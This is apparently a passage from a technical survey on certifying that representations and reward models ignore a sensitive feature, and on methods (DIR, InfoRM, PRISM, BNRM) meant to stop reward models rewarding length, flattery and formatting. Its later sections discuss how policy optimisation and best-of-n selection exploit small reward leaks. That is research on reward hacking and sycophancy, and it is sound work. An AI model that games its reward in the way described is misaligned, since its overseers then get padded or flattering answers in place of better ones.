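| It holds for any distribution of inputs | A bound that holds only for mixtures of Gaussians |
| It holds for any classifier a consumer trains | A bound that covers only kernel models |
| The producer can compute it on real data, and the result is below 1 | A bound containing a quantity that nobody can calculate |

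The FARE method uses a decision tree as its encoder. The tree sorts each input into one of k leaves through a series of yes-or-no tests, and all inputs in the same leaf get the same code. In one tree with six leaves, a single code covers everyone over 24 who has at least a bachelor's degree and works in management, business or science.

An ordinary classification tree chooses the questions that best separate the values of the target Y. FARE chooses questions that minimise

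(1 − γ) · Gini(Y) + γ · (0.5 − Gini(S))

averaged over the leaves. For a two-valued feature, the Gini impurity is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of cases with one of the values. It is 0 when all cases in a leaf agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. The formula therefore favours leaves where Y is nearly constant but the groups are evenly mixed, and γ sets the balance between the two aims.

#### From counts to a ceiling

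With k codes, the best adversary is easy to describe. For each code, it guesses the group in which that code is relatively more common. Its balanced accuracy is

BA(h*) = Σ_i P(z_i) · max[ P(S=0|z_i) / 2P(S=0), P(S=1|z_i) / 2P(S=1) ]

Every quantity here is a proportion, and the Clopper-Pearson interval gives valid limits on a proportion from a count, at any sample size. FARE calculates its bound in three steps:

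1. **Base rates.** It bounds the two groups' shares of the population, P(S=0) and P(S=1), using the training data. The chance of an error here is at most 0.5%.
2. **Cells.** It finds an upper limit on the bracketed maximum for each code, using data that played no part in building the tree. It divides a 4% chance of error among the k codes, so that all k limits hold together.
3. **Sum.** On a third set of data, it averages these limits according to how often each code occurs and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality. This adds another 0.5% chance of error.

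If the result is S*, then with 95% confidence no classifier that reads only the codes has a parity gap above 2S* − 1.

Using more codes weakens the bound. Suppose Z is independent of S, the two groups are equally common, and the producer has 10,000 cases for the second step. With ten codes of 1,000 cases each, all split evenly between the groups, the bound is about 0.09. With 100 codes of 100 cases each, it is about 0.35, because each code's limit is estimated from fewer cases and has to hold with higher confidence.

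Jovanović and colleagues found the same pattern on real data when they varied the maximum number of codes under two settings.

| Maximum number of codes | Fairness setting: accuracy | Measured gap | Ceiling | Accuracy setting: accuracy | Measured gap | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73.5% | 0.001 | 0.028 | 78.6% | 0.081 | 0.138 |
| 8 | 77.3% | 0.007 | 0.041 | 80.2% | 0.080 | 0.163 |
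| 20 | 77.4% | 0.008 | 0.072 | 81.0% | 0.062 | 0.229 |
| 50 | 77.7% | 0.004 | 0.082 | 81.2% | 0.058 | 0.303 |

The ceiling more than doubled under the accuracy setting, while the measured gap fell. The measured gap comes from a classifier trained to be accurate, but the ceiling also covers consumers who try to discriminate, and finer codes give them more information to use.

#### How useful the ceilings are

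The researchers tested one certificate more closely on a set of health records, with age above or below 60 as the feature to hide. A classifier trained on the codes was 79.3% accurate and had a gap of 26.2 percentage points, below the certified ceiling of 39.1. They then trained 24 classifiers of various kinds on the same codes, half to be accurate and half to be as unfair as possible, and every gap was below the ceiling. This tests the calculation more than it adds evidence for the theorem, since any classifier that reads k codes is a table with k entries.

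Under a ceiling of 39.1 points, a consumer could still approve 60% of one group and 21% of the other. The ceilings were often higher when the researchers reused representations for five new tasks, each predicting a group of medical conditions. For representations with a measured gap of at most 20 points, the ceilings ranged from 48 to 73 points. For those with a measured gap of at most 5 points, three tasks had a ceiling of 12 points, but the other two had ceilings of 43 and 57. Luo and colleagues also found in 2025 that FARE's ceilings were often several times the limit a user wanted, although the measured gaps usually stayed within that limit.

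A ceiling on the parity gap also gives a ceiling on mutual information. If the total variation distance between the groups is t, then Z behaves as if it came from a distribution common to both groups with probability 1 − t and from a group-specific one with probability t. Only the group-specific draws can reveal S, and they reveal at most H(S), so

I(Z;S) ≤ t · H(S)

The ceiling of 39.1 points therefore limits the mutual information to 0.27 nats. This is a valid upper bound from a finite sample, which neural estimators cannot provide.

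The three steps work for any encoder with a finite set of codes, so a developer could group a language model's hidden states into clusters and certify the clusters. Jovanović and colleagues tried clustering on census records, but it did much worse than their trees because the clustering ignored S. A code from a set of 50 can also carry at most ln 50, or about 3.9 nats, of information in total about an answer, including its quality.

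### Noise of a known size

Some encoders are random by design. For each input, they calculate a mean μ and a variance σ² for every coordinate, then draw Z from the corresponding normal distribution. The developer therefore knows the exact distribution of Z for each input, even though the distribution for each group remains unknown. The divergence of one coordinate from a standard normal distribution is

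½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

The sum of this over the coordinates, averaged over inputs, is an upper bound on the information Z carries about everything the encoder reads, and so about S. A developer can calculate the sum for one input at a time, so bounding the information reduces to the standard problem of estimating an average.

#### A test that can refuse

FRG (Luo et al., 2023) uses this bound to test whether an encoder keeps the parity gap within a given limit. The user chooses that limit and an error probability δ. FRG trains one encoder on part of the data and uses the rest to calculate an upper confidence limit on the information. If the upper confidence limit is too high, FRG returns "No Solution Found". It tests only one encoder because testing more until one passed would eventually let an unfair encoder through by chance.

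Luo and colleagues prove that the method returns an unfair encoder in at most a fraction δ of all runs, including runs where it refuses to return one. Among the encoders it does return, the unfair fraction can exceed δ. If training always produced unfair encoders and 10% of them passed by chance, every encoder the method returned would be unfair.

The confidence limit comes from Student's t-test, which assumes that the estimates are normally distributed or that the sample is large enough for their average to be nearly so. Rare extreme values can break this assumption. Suppose the divergence is 0.003 nats for almost every input but 100 nats for one in 10,000. The true average is 0.013 nats. A sample of 2,000 contains none of the exceptional inputs 82% of the time, and the t-test then gives an upper limit of 0.003. The limit on the average is therefore wrong far more often than its stated 10%,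 although the parity gap is still small because the exceptions are so rare.

Hoeffding's inequality doesn't assume normality, but it requires much more data and a known maximum for the divergence. For a gap of 0.2 on the Adult census records, the theorem behind FRG requires an average divergence of at most 0.0044 nats. If no input's divergence could exceed 1 nat, reducing Hoeffding's margin to 0.0044 at 90% confidence would take about 60,000 set-aside records, more than the whole dataset contains.

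Because the bound covers everything the encoder reads, the limit of 0.0044 nats also applies to income, the target in Adult. By the same argument that limits the parity gap, no classifier could predict income from Z with balanced accuracy above about 55%, so poor predictions were unavoidable.

Luo and colleagues responded by loosening the limit. To keep the gap below 0.08 on Adult, the theorem requires a limit of about 0.0007 nats, but they allowed 0.32, based on the information bounds of earlier representations with small measured gaps. The measured gaps then stayed below 0.08 in at least 90% of runs. They acknowledge that this gives up the formal guarantee. If all 0.32 nats concerned sex, the gap could be as large as 0.79.

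Luo and colleagues' 2025 method assumes an optimal adversary instead of bounding the information. It still uses the t-test, because they found Hoeffding's inequality too conservative. On the Adult dataset, they set aside about 2,500 records, roughly 800 of them from the smaller group. With 800 pairs, Hoeffding's margin alone would be about 0.09, more than twice the strictest limit they tested.

#### Blurred total variation distance

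Hore and Barber removed the need for both normality and an optimal adversary. They add the same kind of noise to every representation and measure the distance between the groups afterwards:

TV_h(P,Q) = TV(P with noise of size h, Q with noise of size h)

They call this the blurred total variation distance. It never exceeds the ordinary distance, approaches it as h shrinks to zero, and falls to zero as h grows. With n cases from one group and m from the other, the following holds with probability at least 1 − α for any two distributions in any number of dimensions:

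TV_h(P,Q) ≤ TV_h(sample of P, sample of Q) + √[ (ln(1/α)/2) · (1/n + 1/m) ]

The sample version places a small cloud of noise around each observed point and compares the two groups' combined clouds. On average it overestimates the true blurred distance, because random differences between samples make the groups look further apart. It also rarely falls far below its average, because changing one observation in a group of n moves it by at most 1/n. With 10,000 cases per group, the true blurred distance is at most the sample value plus 0.017, with 95% confidence.

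This bound covers the example with ten billion cells, where S depends on which tiny interval contains Z. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 spreads each value over more than 100 million cells and averages out their coin tosses, so the distance between the groups falls from 1 to about 0.00004. If the model adds this noise before any later stage uses Z, the distance measured with noise is the true distance for those stages, and the ordinary parity guarantee applies. If the auditor adds noise only during the test, the certificate applies only to the noisy representation, which the model doesn't use, and the real one still reveals S completely.

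The consumer must also get only one noisy reading of each input. Averaging 100 readings with independent noise reduces the noise to a tenth of its original size, so the original certificate no longer applies.

The developer must either choose the noise level h without looking at the data used for the bound, or use a slightly looser bound that holds for all noise levels at once.

#### What happens in high dimensions

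The bound stays valid in high dimensions but usually stops being informative. Points spread through a high-dimensional space are far apart, so their noise clouds barely overlap, and even samples from two identical groups look completely different. Hore and Barber prove that no other distribution-free method can avoid this when the representations lie within a ball of radius 1 and are spread fairly evenly through it. If the number of dimensions is large compared with ln n, any valid upper bound is close to 1 with probability about 1 − α unless h is at least on the order of 1/√(ln n). For 10,000 cases, ln n is only 9.2, whereas a language model's hidden state has thousands of coordinates.

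Very large noise limits the blurred distance without any data. For any two distributions within the same ball, this distance is at most 0.8/h, so noise with h = 8 limits it to 0.1. But the same limit applies to every pair of groups, including good and bad answers, so no classifier could approve good answers at a rate more than 0.1 higher than its rate for bad ones.

The relevant dimension is that of the space the representations actually occupy. If they all lie in a flat k-dimensional subspace, the blurred distance is exactly the same as it would be in k dimensions, and if they only lie close to one, it changes little. Hore and Barber simulated 200 cases from each of two groups in 20 dimensions. The measured blurred distance distinguished identical groups from different ones when nearly all the variation was along one direction, but not when the variation was similar in all directions. The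 bound is valid even if the developer doesn't know k. It is not yet known whether similar results hold for curved surfaces, which may describe neural representations better.

For a reward model, the simplest approach would be to add noise to the score itself, which has only one dimension. With 10,000 long and 10,000 short answers, the developer could certify the distance between their noisy scores to within 0.017, and the certificate would cover anything computed from one noisy score per answer. However, the noise would make the scores less reliable. If its standard deviation were 1, it would reverse the order of two answers 24% of the time when their original scores differ by one point.

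### Only the final output

A developer who needs assurance only about the model's decisions can ignore the representation. Suppose a reward model chooses between two answers, and S records whether the first answer is longer. The output is one bit, so the developer only needs to compare how often the model chooses the first answer when it is longer and when it is shorter.

With 10,000 pairs in each group, Hoeffding's inequality gives each rate to within 1.5 percentage points at 97.5% confidence. Both intervals then hold together with at least 95% confidence, so the gap between the rates is known to within about 3 points. If the model chooses the first answer in 52% of pairs where that answer is longer and 49% where it is shorter, the measured gap is 3 points and the certified ceiling is about 6. The mutual information between the choice and S is then at most 0.04 nats. Applying the inequality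 directly to the gap reduces the margin of error from 3 points to 1.9.

This works for a network of any size. It requires only that the pairs are independent draws from the distribution of interest and that the developer did not use them to train or select the model. If reliable labels show which answer is better, the developer can certify independence given the true label by calculating the gap separately for pairs where the first answer is better and pairs where it is worse. The margins are the same if each of the four groups contains 10,000 pairs, and slightly wider if all the intervals must hold simultaneously.

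The result covers only the version of S that the developer measured. For example, a model that favours answers twice as long as the alternative but penalises slightly longer ones could have no gap between "longer" and "shorter" answers.

A similar calculation works for a continuous score. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, which Luo and colleagues mention as an alternative to the t-test, bounds the error in the measured share of scores below a cutoff, for all cutoffs at once. With 10,000 answers per group, this error is again at most 1.5 points at 97.5% confidence, so the developer can certify the gap for every rule that accepts scores above a threshold. The inequality doesn't cover rules that use the score in other ways, such as those that depend on its tenth decimal place.

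#### Certificates for large language models

Jovanović et al. and Luo et al. tested their methods on personal records and, in one case, photographs of faces. Hore and Barber used simulated data. Researchers have also issued certificates for large language models, but these concern the models' outputs.

*Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calculates high-confidence bounds on the probability that a model's responses are unbiased when prompts differ in the demographic group they mention. Because the prompts come from a specified distribution, the developer can sample as many as needed and count the biased responses. This method is closer to testing counterfactual invariance than to testing independence.

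An earlier version, *Quantitative Certification of Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), explains the choice of this approach. Deterministic methods need access to the model's internals and do not scale to large language models. Randomized smoothing, which averages a model's behaviour over noisy inputs, certifies only the smoothed model, which takes orders of magnitude more computation to run. The paper also argues that searching for a model that never gives a biased response to any prompt is futile, so a certificate should bound how often bias occurs.

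*Lumos* (2025) provides a language for specifying such tests, including one for counterfactual bias. Its examples use 200 or 1,000 samples with Clopper-Pearson limits at 95% confidence. If no sampled response fails, the upper limit on the true failure rate is 1.8% with 200 samples and 0.37% with 1,000.

*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) uses Clopper-Pearson limits to certify a different property, the error rate of language models that judge whether a message is an attack. If a judge with a fixed prompt misses 10 of 1,000 attacks, its true miss rate is at most 1.7% with 95% confidence. A developer could also certify a limit on the gap between the miss rates for long and short attacks by bounding each rate separately.

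At each step of text generation, *COFT* (2026) runs the language model on the original prompt and on a version with the sensitive attribute changed, then blends the two sets of scores for possible next tokens. It keeps only tokens with enough support under both prompts. If new contexts are statistically like those used for calibration, the kept tokens are guaranteed to include the true next token with a chosen probability. This guarantee does not limit how much the finished text depends on the attribute.

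#### Readers the output certificate leaves out

An output certificate covers only what later stages compute from that output. Suppose a reward model chooses the longer answer in exactly half of all pairs, whichever answer comes first. Longer answers win by 5 points, and shorter ones win by 0.1. The choice is independent of length, so with enough pairs the certified ceiling would be close to zero. But longer answers score 2.45 points higher on average, and a policy trained on the scores would be rewarded for length.

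The developer could also certify the average score difference after clipping the scores to a fixed range. With 10,000 answers of each kind, the margin would be 1.9% of that range. Another team might still recover the length of every answer by training a model on the reward model's hidden states.

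## Do these constraints stop reward models from rewarding length, flattery and format?

Information penalties have almost stopped reward models from responding to formatting that researchers planted in the training data, but they have only slightly weakened the link between score and answer length. Developers have mostly used these penalties during training and have not certified that the resulting models ignore a feature. The evidence therefore consists of correlations and benchmark scores, which sometimes support different conclusions about whether a model has stopped using a feature.

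The most direct use of mutual information is Debiasing via Information optimization for Reward models (DIR), which Li and colleagues published in December 2025.

### How DIR works

Let X be a prompt with two answers, Y the answer that annotators preferred, Ŷ the answer that the model prefers, and S a label for whether the preferred answer is the longer one. DIR's stated objective is

maximise I(Y;X) − λ · I(Ŷ;S)

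The paper uses the same symbol for Y and Ŷ, which hides a difference between the two terms. I(Y;X) is a fixed property of the data, so training cannot raise it. Lowering the Bradley-Terry loss is ordinary preference training and only raises a lower bound on I(Y;X), so all the debiasing comes from the second term.

To limit that term, Li and colleagues take the model's last hidden states for the two answers and subtract one from the other. With this difference as Z, they use the chain

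I(Ŷ;S) ≤ I(Z;S) ≤ CLUB(Z;S)

The first step uses the data processing inequality, and the second uses the contrastive log-ratio upper bound (CLUB). Training then minimises the Bradley-Terry loss plus λ times the CLUB value.

CLUB requires the probability of S given Z, which DIR estimates with a two-layer classifier. Training alternates between updating the classifier and updating the reward model, as is usual with CLUB. The loss printed in the paper has a minus sign that would make training increase the CLUB estimate instead of lowering it. The reported reductions in bias suggest that the code does not have this error.

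The classifier's learning rate is 500 times the reward model's, which helps it adapt as Z changes. On eight GPUs, training took 67 minutes, compared with 50 for a standard reward model. Li and colleagues reduced length to "longer or shorter" because they thought an exact number of tokens would be too hard to predict from the hidden states. Their labels for flattery and format are also categories.

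### Which links in the chain hold

The paper presents DIR as theoretically justified. The first inequality holds because a standard reward model computes the gap between two scores from Z alone.

In their appendix, Li and colleagues prove the second inequality only for the true probability of S given Z, then substitute the trained classifier. The bound therefore depends on the condition that users of CLUB cannot check, and there is reason to expect that condition to fail here. Without added noise, almost every pair of answers has its own Z, so I(Z;S) stays close to H(S) throughout training. If the CLUB estimate approaches zero while S still varies, it is therefore no longer an upper bound.

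The penalty controls only how well one small classifier can predict S while Z keeps changing. Adversarial training has the same limitation, and new classifiers have often recovered information that the original adversary missed. Li and colleagues do not report testing a finished DIR model with a new classifier. They also conclude that the scores can remain unaffected by the feature. Even exact independence would not guarantee this, because a model can use a feature and still produce outputs independent of it.

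DIR always places the preferred answer first, so Ŷ records whether the model's choice matches the annotators'. I(Ŷ;S) is therefore zero if the model matches them equally often whether the preferred answer is longer or shorter. This is independence given the true label. A perfect judge of quality would satisfy it, so it avoids the loss of accuracy that comes with marginal independence.

Suppose annotators preferred the longer answer in half of the pairs, and a model agrees with them in 90% of those pairs but only 60% of the others. I(Ŷ;S) is then 0.06 nats, which DIR can penalise. But a model that reproduced all the annotators' choices would have an I(Ŷ;S) of zero, even if they had often chosen long answers only for their length. The constraint therefore works against a bias that the model adds to the labels, but gives much less protection against a bias already in them.

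### The effect on length

Li and colleagues trained reward models from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the Skywork preference dataset and tested them on RM-Bench, a benchmark that presents correct and incorrect answers in different styles. The correlation between score and length was 0.533 for the standard model and 0.468 for DIR, the lowest of the methods they compared. Squaring these correlations shows that a linear relationship with length accounts for 28% of the variation in the standard model's scores and 22% in DIR's.

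Longer answers may be better, so a leftover correlation of 0.468 does not prove that the model uses length. Lamparth and colleagues cite evidence that reward scores rise with length when the extra words add information, and that the rise flattens beyond roughly 100 tokens. In a study they also cite, two earlier methods reduced the correlation but lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer.

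In DIR's training data, the preferred answers were shorter on average than the rejected ones (623 tokens against 707, including the prompt). Li and colleagues take the standard model's correlation of 0.533 as a sign that Bradley-Terry training teaches a model to reward longer answers even from such data. The correlation could also mean that the longer answers in RM-Bench contain more of what the model learned to reward.

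Pooling answers to different prompts can also create a correlation between length and score, if some prompts call for long answers and the model happens to score every answer to those prompts highly. But raising the scores of all answers to a prompt by the same amount doesn't change which answer wins.

*One Bias After Another* reports that, across five reward models, the correlation between reward and length averaged 0.316 in absolute value when answers to all prompts were pooled, but only 0.10 among answers to the same prompt. A calibration method that Huang and colleagues proposed in 2024 reduced the pooled average to 0.037 but slightly raised the within-prompt average to 0.116. For the smallest Skywork model, the within-prompt correlation went from 0.088 to −0.228, so a mild preference for long answers became a stronger preference for short ones. DIR's figure of 0.468 comes from a plot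 that pools all RM-Bench answers, so it doesn't measure the correlation within prompts.

Li and colleagues also used their reward models to train chatbots. On the ArenaHard benchmark, the starting model's answers averaged 754 tokens. Training with ALBM, an earlier method that penalises the correlation with length, reduced the average to 722, while DIR reduced it to 679. A language-model judge, instructed to count conciseness as a merit, preferred the DIR chatbot to the starting model in 54.3% of comparisons.

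Average accuracy on nine other benchmarks rose from 62.8% to 66.2%. About three-quarters of that gain came from one trivia test, where accuracy rose by 23 points.

### Planted formatting

The format experiment is the best evidence for DIR. Li and colleagues added pairs with false labels to 71,600 preference pairs. In 0.7% of the training pairs, they marked an answer in bold type as better than the identical answer without it, and in another 1.4% they falsely marked a list as better. They then measured how often each reward model scored the formatted version higher.

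| | Standard model | Standard model, planted pairs removed | Format Decoupling | DIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold version preferred | 89.0% | 49.0% | 50.5% | 51.2% |
| List version preferred | 92.5% | 52.5% | 53.0% | 52.0% |
| RewardBench, Chat | 98.3% | 92.2% | 97.2% | 93.0% |
| RewardBench, Chat Hard | 71.4% | 64.4% | 72.8% | 80.1% |
| RewardBench, Safety | 83.1% | 75.5% | 82.9% | 89.6% |
| RewardBench, Reasoning | 85.1% | 81.4% | 89.7% | 92.2% |

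The bold test changes only the formatting, so it measures something close to counterfactual invariance. DIR came within about two percentage points of the ideal 50% on both kinds of formatting. Removing the planted pairs did about as well, and so did Format Decoupling, an older method that penalises correlation.

DIR's advantage was therefore in general accuracy. It beat the standard model on three of the four parts of RewardBench, a test of how often a reward model picks the better answer, but scored 5.3 points lower on ordinary chat.

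The second column is a reason to be cautious about these gains. Removing about 2% of the training data, all of it mislabelled, lowered the four scores by between 3.7 and 7.6 points. Li and colleagues attribute this to crude filtering. But such a small deletion should not lower the scores so much, and ordinary variation between training runs may explain part of both the losses and DIR's gains.

Planted formatting is also easier to remove than natural formatting, because it is unrelated to quality and the developers know exactly what it looks like. "Format" covers many separate features. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) treats paragraph breaks, bold type and exclamation marks as different biases and measures each with its own count. A penalty on bold type and lists does not limit a preference for exclamation marks.

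### Planted flattery

To test for flattery, Li and colleagues inserted the sentence "Yes, you are right." into 20%, 40% or 80% of the training examples. They put it in the preferred answer in 30%, 50% or 70% of those examples and in the rejected answer in the rest. They then compared accuracy on unaltered test pairs and on pairs where the rejected answer began with the sentence.

In the hardest case, with 80% of examples altered and the sentence usually in the preferred answer, the standard model was 79.7% accurate on the flattering pairs. InfoRM, which compresses the whole representation, reached 84.0%, and DIR reached 86.2%. DIR had the highest accuracy on flattering pairs in eight of the nine combinations.

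But a model can have high accuracy on these pairs without ignoring the sentence. If it has learned to penalize the sentence, it will do especially well when the sentence appears only in rejected answers. The better measure of invariance is the change in accuracy between the two kinds of test pair, which should be zero.

| Share of examples altered | How often the sentence was in the preferred answer | Change, standard model | Change, InfoRM | Change, DIR |
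|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | +2.9 | +2.2 | +6.5 |
| 40% | 50% | −2.2 | +0.6 | −0.7 |
| 40% | 70% | −1.8 | +0.9 | +1.2 |
| 80% | 30% | +8.4 | +2.4 | +4.2 |
| 80% | 50% | −1.0 | +1.2 | +4.1 |
| 80% | 70% | −6.7 | −2.4 | −1.0 |

Over all nine combinations, the average size of the change was 3.5 points for the standard model, 3.0 for DIR and 1.7 for InfoRM. By this measure, DIR barely improved on the standard model, and InfoRM was affected least, even though its training used no information about the sentence. The paper's overall scores weight the two kinds of pair by the share of altered examples, so the two sets may contain different questions. A difference of a point or two therefore means little, though DIR's increase of 6.5 points is harder to dismiss.

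Li and colleagues also penalised length and flattery together. With 40% of examples altered and the sentence usually in the preferred answer, accuracy on flattering pairs was 82.6% for the standard model, 88.6% with the flattery penalty alone and 84.4% with both penalties. Adding the length penalty removed most of that improvement. This may be because reward models can represent the two features similarly. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Beigi and colleagues in which answers exploiting length and answers exploiting flattery occupied nearly the same regions of a reward model's representation.

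### What the rival methods do

InfoRM, which Miao and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses an information bottleneck. It penalises all the information that Z carries about the input and rewards information about the preference, so nobody has to specify which feature to remove. Li and colleagues object, correctly in principle, that it cannot guarantee the removal of a bias because its objective doesn't refer to one. Recording which answer is longer takes at most 0.69 nats and often helps to predict the label, so compression is unlikely to remove this information. However, InfoRM performed well in the flattery test.

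Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, similarly object that information-bottleneck methods rely on implicit notions of relevance. They also say that methods that correct specific, labelled biases usually generalise poorly. This second objection applies to DIR, although Zhuo Li, the first author of the DIR paper, is one of their coauthors.

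#### Causal reward modelling

In January 2025, Chaoqi Wang and colleagues proposed a causal reward model that adds the maximum mean discrepancy, a kernel distance, to the training loss. Li and colleagues describe this penalty as pulling together the distributions of preferred and rejected answers, and warn that it could make the model give similar scores to answers of different quality. They did not test this because the code was not public.

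Lamparth and colleagues describe the penalty as enforcing a necessary condition for counterfactual invariance. This condition compares answers that differ in the unwanted feature. The objection would be serious if the penalty compared preferred answers with rejected ones, but as described, it risks removing useful distinctions only where the unwanted feature is associated with quality. The condition is not sufficient, however, and they conclude that the method cannot guarantee invariance.

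On film and business reviews, chatbots trained with the basic version of the penalty relied less on irrelevant concepts and judged sentiment more accurately. A conditional version lowered accuracy on the film reviews by up to 21 points, although Lamparth and colleagues note that a failed training run could explain the drop.

#### PRISM

In *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) describe changes such as lengthening an answer or altering its tone as a mathematical group of operations, and look for rewards that stay the same under all of them. Every operation in a group has an inverse, but cutting 200 words from an answer has none, because the missing words can't be recovered from the shorter text.

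The practical method, PRISM, instead measures several features of each answer. It counts characters, calculates the variety of the vocabulary, and asks GPT-4o to rate qualities such as flattery from 0 to 10. Its loss is

−ln σ(R_w − R_l − λ₁K) + λ₂ · (sum of squared correlations between reward and features)

R_w and R_l are the scores of the preferred and rejected answers. K is close to 1 when the two answers have similar features and close to 0 when they differ, so the model has to separate similar-looking answers by a slightly wider margin.

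The kernel term has little influence at the settings used, because Ye and colleagues never set λ₁ above 0.1. For a pair with equal scores, a margin of 0.1 raises the pair's weight in training by only about 5%. Most of the direct pressure against unwanted features must therefore come from the second term, which penalises only linear relationships. DIR's developers reject correlation penalties for this reason.

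The measured features also include GPT-4o's rating of helpfulness, which a reward model is supposed to track. The accompanying theorem bounds the model's expected preference loss but does not bound how much its scores depend on any feature.

PRISM's scores had near-zero correlations with length, tone and flattery on RM-Bench. Training penalised correlations with such features, so the result shows that the penalty worked on new data but does not rule out nonlinear relationships. PRISM's overall accuracy on RewardBench was 87.8%, compared with 87.0% for the next-best method listed.

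#### BNRM

The Bayesian Non-negative Reward Model (BNRM) of Duan and colleagues uses no labels for biases at all. It turns each answer into a list of non-negative factors θ and multiplies them by non-negative weights Φ that all answers share:

R = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + … + θ_KΦ_K

Training favours solutions in which most factors and weights are close to zero. This is meant to make each answer activate a few meaningful factors and to leave factors that reflect superficial habits with almost no weight. But the objective doesn't identify length as superficial, so a factor for length could keep a large weight if length predicts the labels well.

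In a test with the small model Gemma-2B, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.488 to 0.123. This result is not comparable with DIR's much smaller fall, because Duan and colleagues used a different language model, different training data and only the hardest part of RM-Bench.

They also report that a chatbot trained with BNRM averaged 75.0%, against 62.8% for the starting model, but the first average covers eight benchmarks and the second covers nine. On the same eight, the starting model averages 67.5% and the chatbot trained with DIR averages 71.0%. For a second starting model, correcting the comparison reduces BNRM's reported gain from 6.6 points to 0.2, and DIR's chatbot does better than BNRM's.

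### When the correlation falls but the preference remains

RM-Bench tests reliance on style more directly than correlation does. Style favours the correct answer in its Easy pairs, while in its Hard pairs the incorrect answer is longer and better formatted. A reward model that ignored style would be about equally accurate on both.

| Reward model | Correlation of score with length | Accuracy, Easy | Accuracy, Hard |
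|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model, Li and colleagues | 0.48 | 89.0% | 39.9% |
| DIR, λ = 1 | 0.42 | 88.7% | 44.3% |
| DIR, λ = 10, other training data | Not stated | 74.9% | 64.4% |
| PRISM | Near 0 | 90.6% | 46.9% |
| Standard model, Duan and colleagues | 0.49 | 76.4% | 33.6% |
| BNRM | 0.12 | 82.9% | About 36% |

The first two rows come from models trained on the data with planted flattery. Duan and colleagues measured their correlations only on Hard pairs. The last figure follows from BNRM's overall score.

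PRISM's correlation with length was near zero, but it was wrong on more than half of the Hard pairs. A standard Skywork model in the same comparison had nearly the same accuracy, 89.0% on Easy pairs and 46.6% on Hard ones. BNRM reduced correlation with length by three-quarters, but the gap between its Easy and Hard accuracy was slightly wider than the standard model's.

These results are compatible because scores vary widely between prompts. A small bonus for style can change which of two closely scored answers to the same prompt ranks higher, yet add little to the correlation with length across all prompts. Some of the bonus may be for formatting, which that correlation would only partly detect.

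DIR with λ = 10 is the only model in the table that came close to ignoring style. Li and colleagues call this setting an overcorrection because accuracy on RewardBench dropped significantly, and they used λ = 1 for their main experiments. They chose the strength of the constraint mainly for its effect on benchmark accuracy, and most of the preference for style remained at λ = 1.

### What independent tests have found

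In their 2026 survey, Lamparth and colleagues classed DIR's outcome as "undetermined" because its experiments don't separate removing a bias from improving generally on other tasks. They gave PRISM the same label because its developers measured three unwanted features and the model could have come to rely on others. They classed causal reward modelling as "not certified".

The most informative test would train new classifiers on the representations that DIR, InfoRM or PRISM produce after training, but nobody appears to have published it. The closest evidence comes from *One Bias After Another*, which trained linear classifiers on five existing reward models to tell padded answers from concise ones and measured their success by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

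AUROC was between 0.996 and 1.000 for the four newer models, which developers had trained on data curated to remove a preference for length, and 0.837 for an older model without such training. Curating the data had changed how the newer models used length, but their final layers still represented it almost perfectly.

The researchers then removed the single direction that best separated long answers from short ones and trained new linear classifiers to tell them apart. AUROC fell to between 0.51 and 0.66 for four of the models but was still 0.77 for the smallest Skywork model, which seems to store length in several directions. The researchers did not try nonlinear classifiers, which have often recovered more of the removed information from other erased representations.

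Removing one direction, found in a simpler way, also reduced the model's use of length. *One Bias After Another* lowered the average size of the within-prompt correlation between length and reward from 0.10 to 0.04 on general questions, and from 0.076 to 0.007 on school mathematics. The method needs no retraining, and the paper makes no claim about mutual information. No published comparison on the same reward model shows whether DIR does better.

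Flattery was harder to remove. The researchers found a direction for agreement with the user's suggested answer and removed it. On the MMLU knowledge test, one model, AllenAI-Llama-8B, then followed wrong suggestions on 36.2% of the questions it could otherwise answer, down from 50.0%. But it also accepted correct suggestions on only 37.2% of the questions it would otherwise get wrong, down from 82.6%.

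New classifiers separated the two kinds of agreement poorly, with an AUROC of no more than 0.77 in any of the five models. DIR's test avoids this difficulty because it uses a fixed sentence at the start of an answer, which has no bearing on whether the answer is right. Agreement with the user is related to correctness because users are often right, so a constraint on all agreement would penalise a reward model for recognising when they are.

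## Does the assurance survive optimisation, new inputs and long outputs?

Every bound and certificate so far applies to one fixed distribution of inputs. Developers change that distribution when they train a policy on a reward model's scores so that it writes different answers. A limit on average leakage gives little protection against a policy that searches for high scores. A limit on what any single score can reveal protects much better, but only while the policy keeps to the kinds of answer the limit covered.

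### How optimisation finds rare leaks

Before training, a policy produces many different answers to the same prompt, and training makes the high-scoring ones more common. A standard objective is the average score minus β times the policy's divergence from its starting point. The policy that maximises this objective multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(R/β), where R is the answer's score, and rescales the results to sum to 1. With β = 0.1, an extra 0.2 points for length multiplies the odds of a long answer over an equally good short one by 7.4.

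Best-of-n sampling has a similar effect and is easier to analyse. The policy writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose the score depends on length for a random 1% of answers. The chance that 100 answers include at least one of these is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

Suppose half of all answers are long, and the affected answers receive a huge bonus only if they are long. As in the earlier example of a rare leak, the parity gap of any decision based on a single answer's score is at most 0.01. But the highest-scoring of 100 answers is long 70% of the time, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 is long 99.7% of the time.

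A faint leak, in which the score is a single bit that matches length 55.9% of the time, carries at least as much information about length as the rare leak. But the selected answer is long at most 55.9% of the time, however many candidates there are, because neither value of the score is stronger evidence of length than that.

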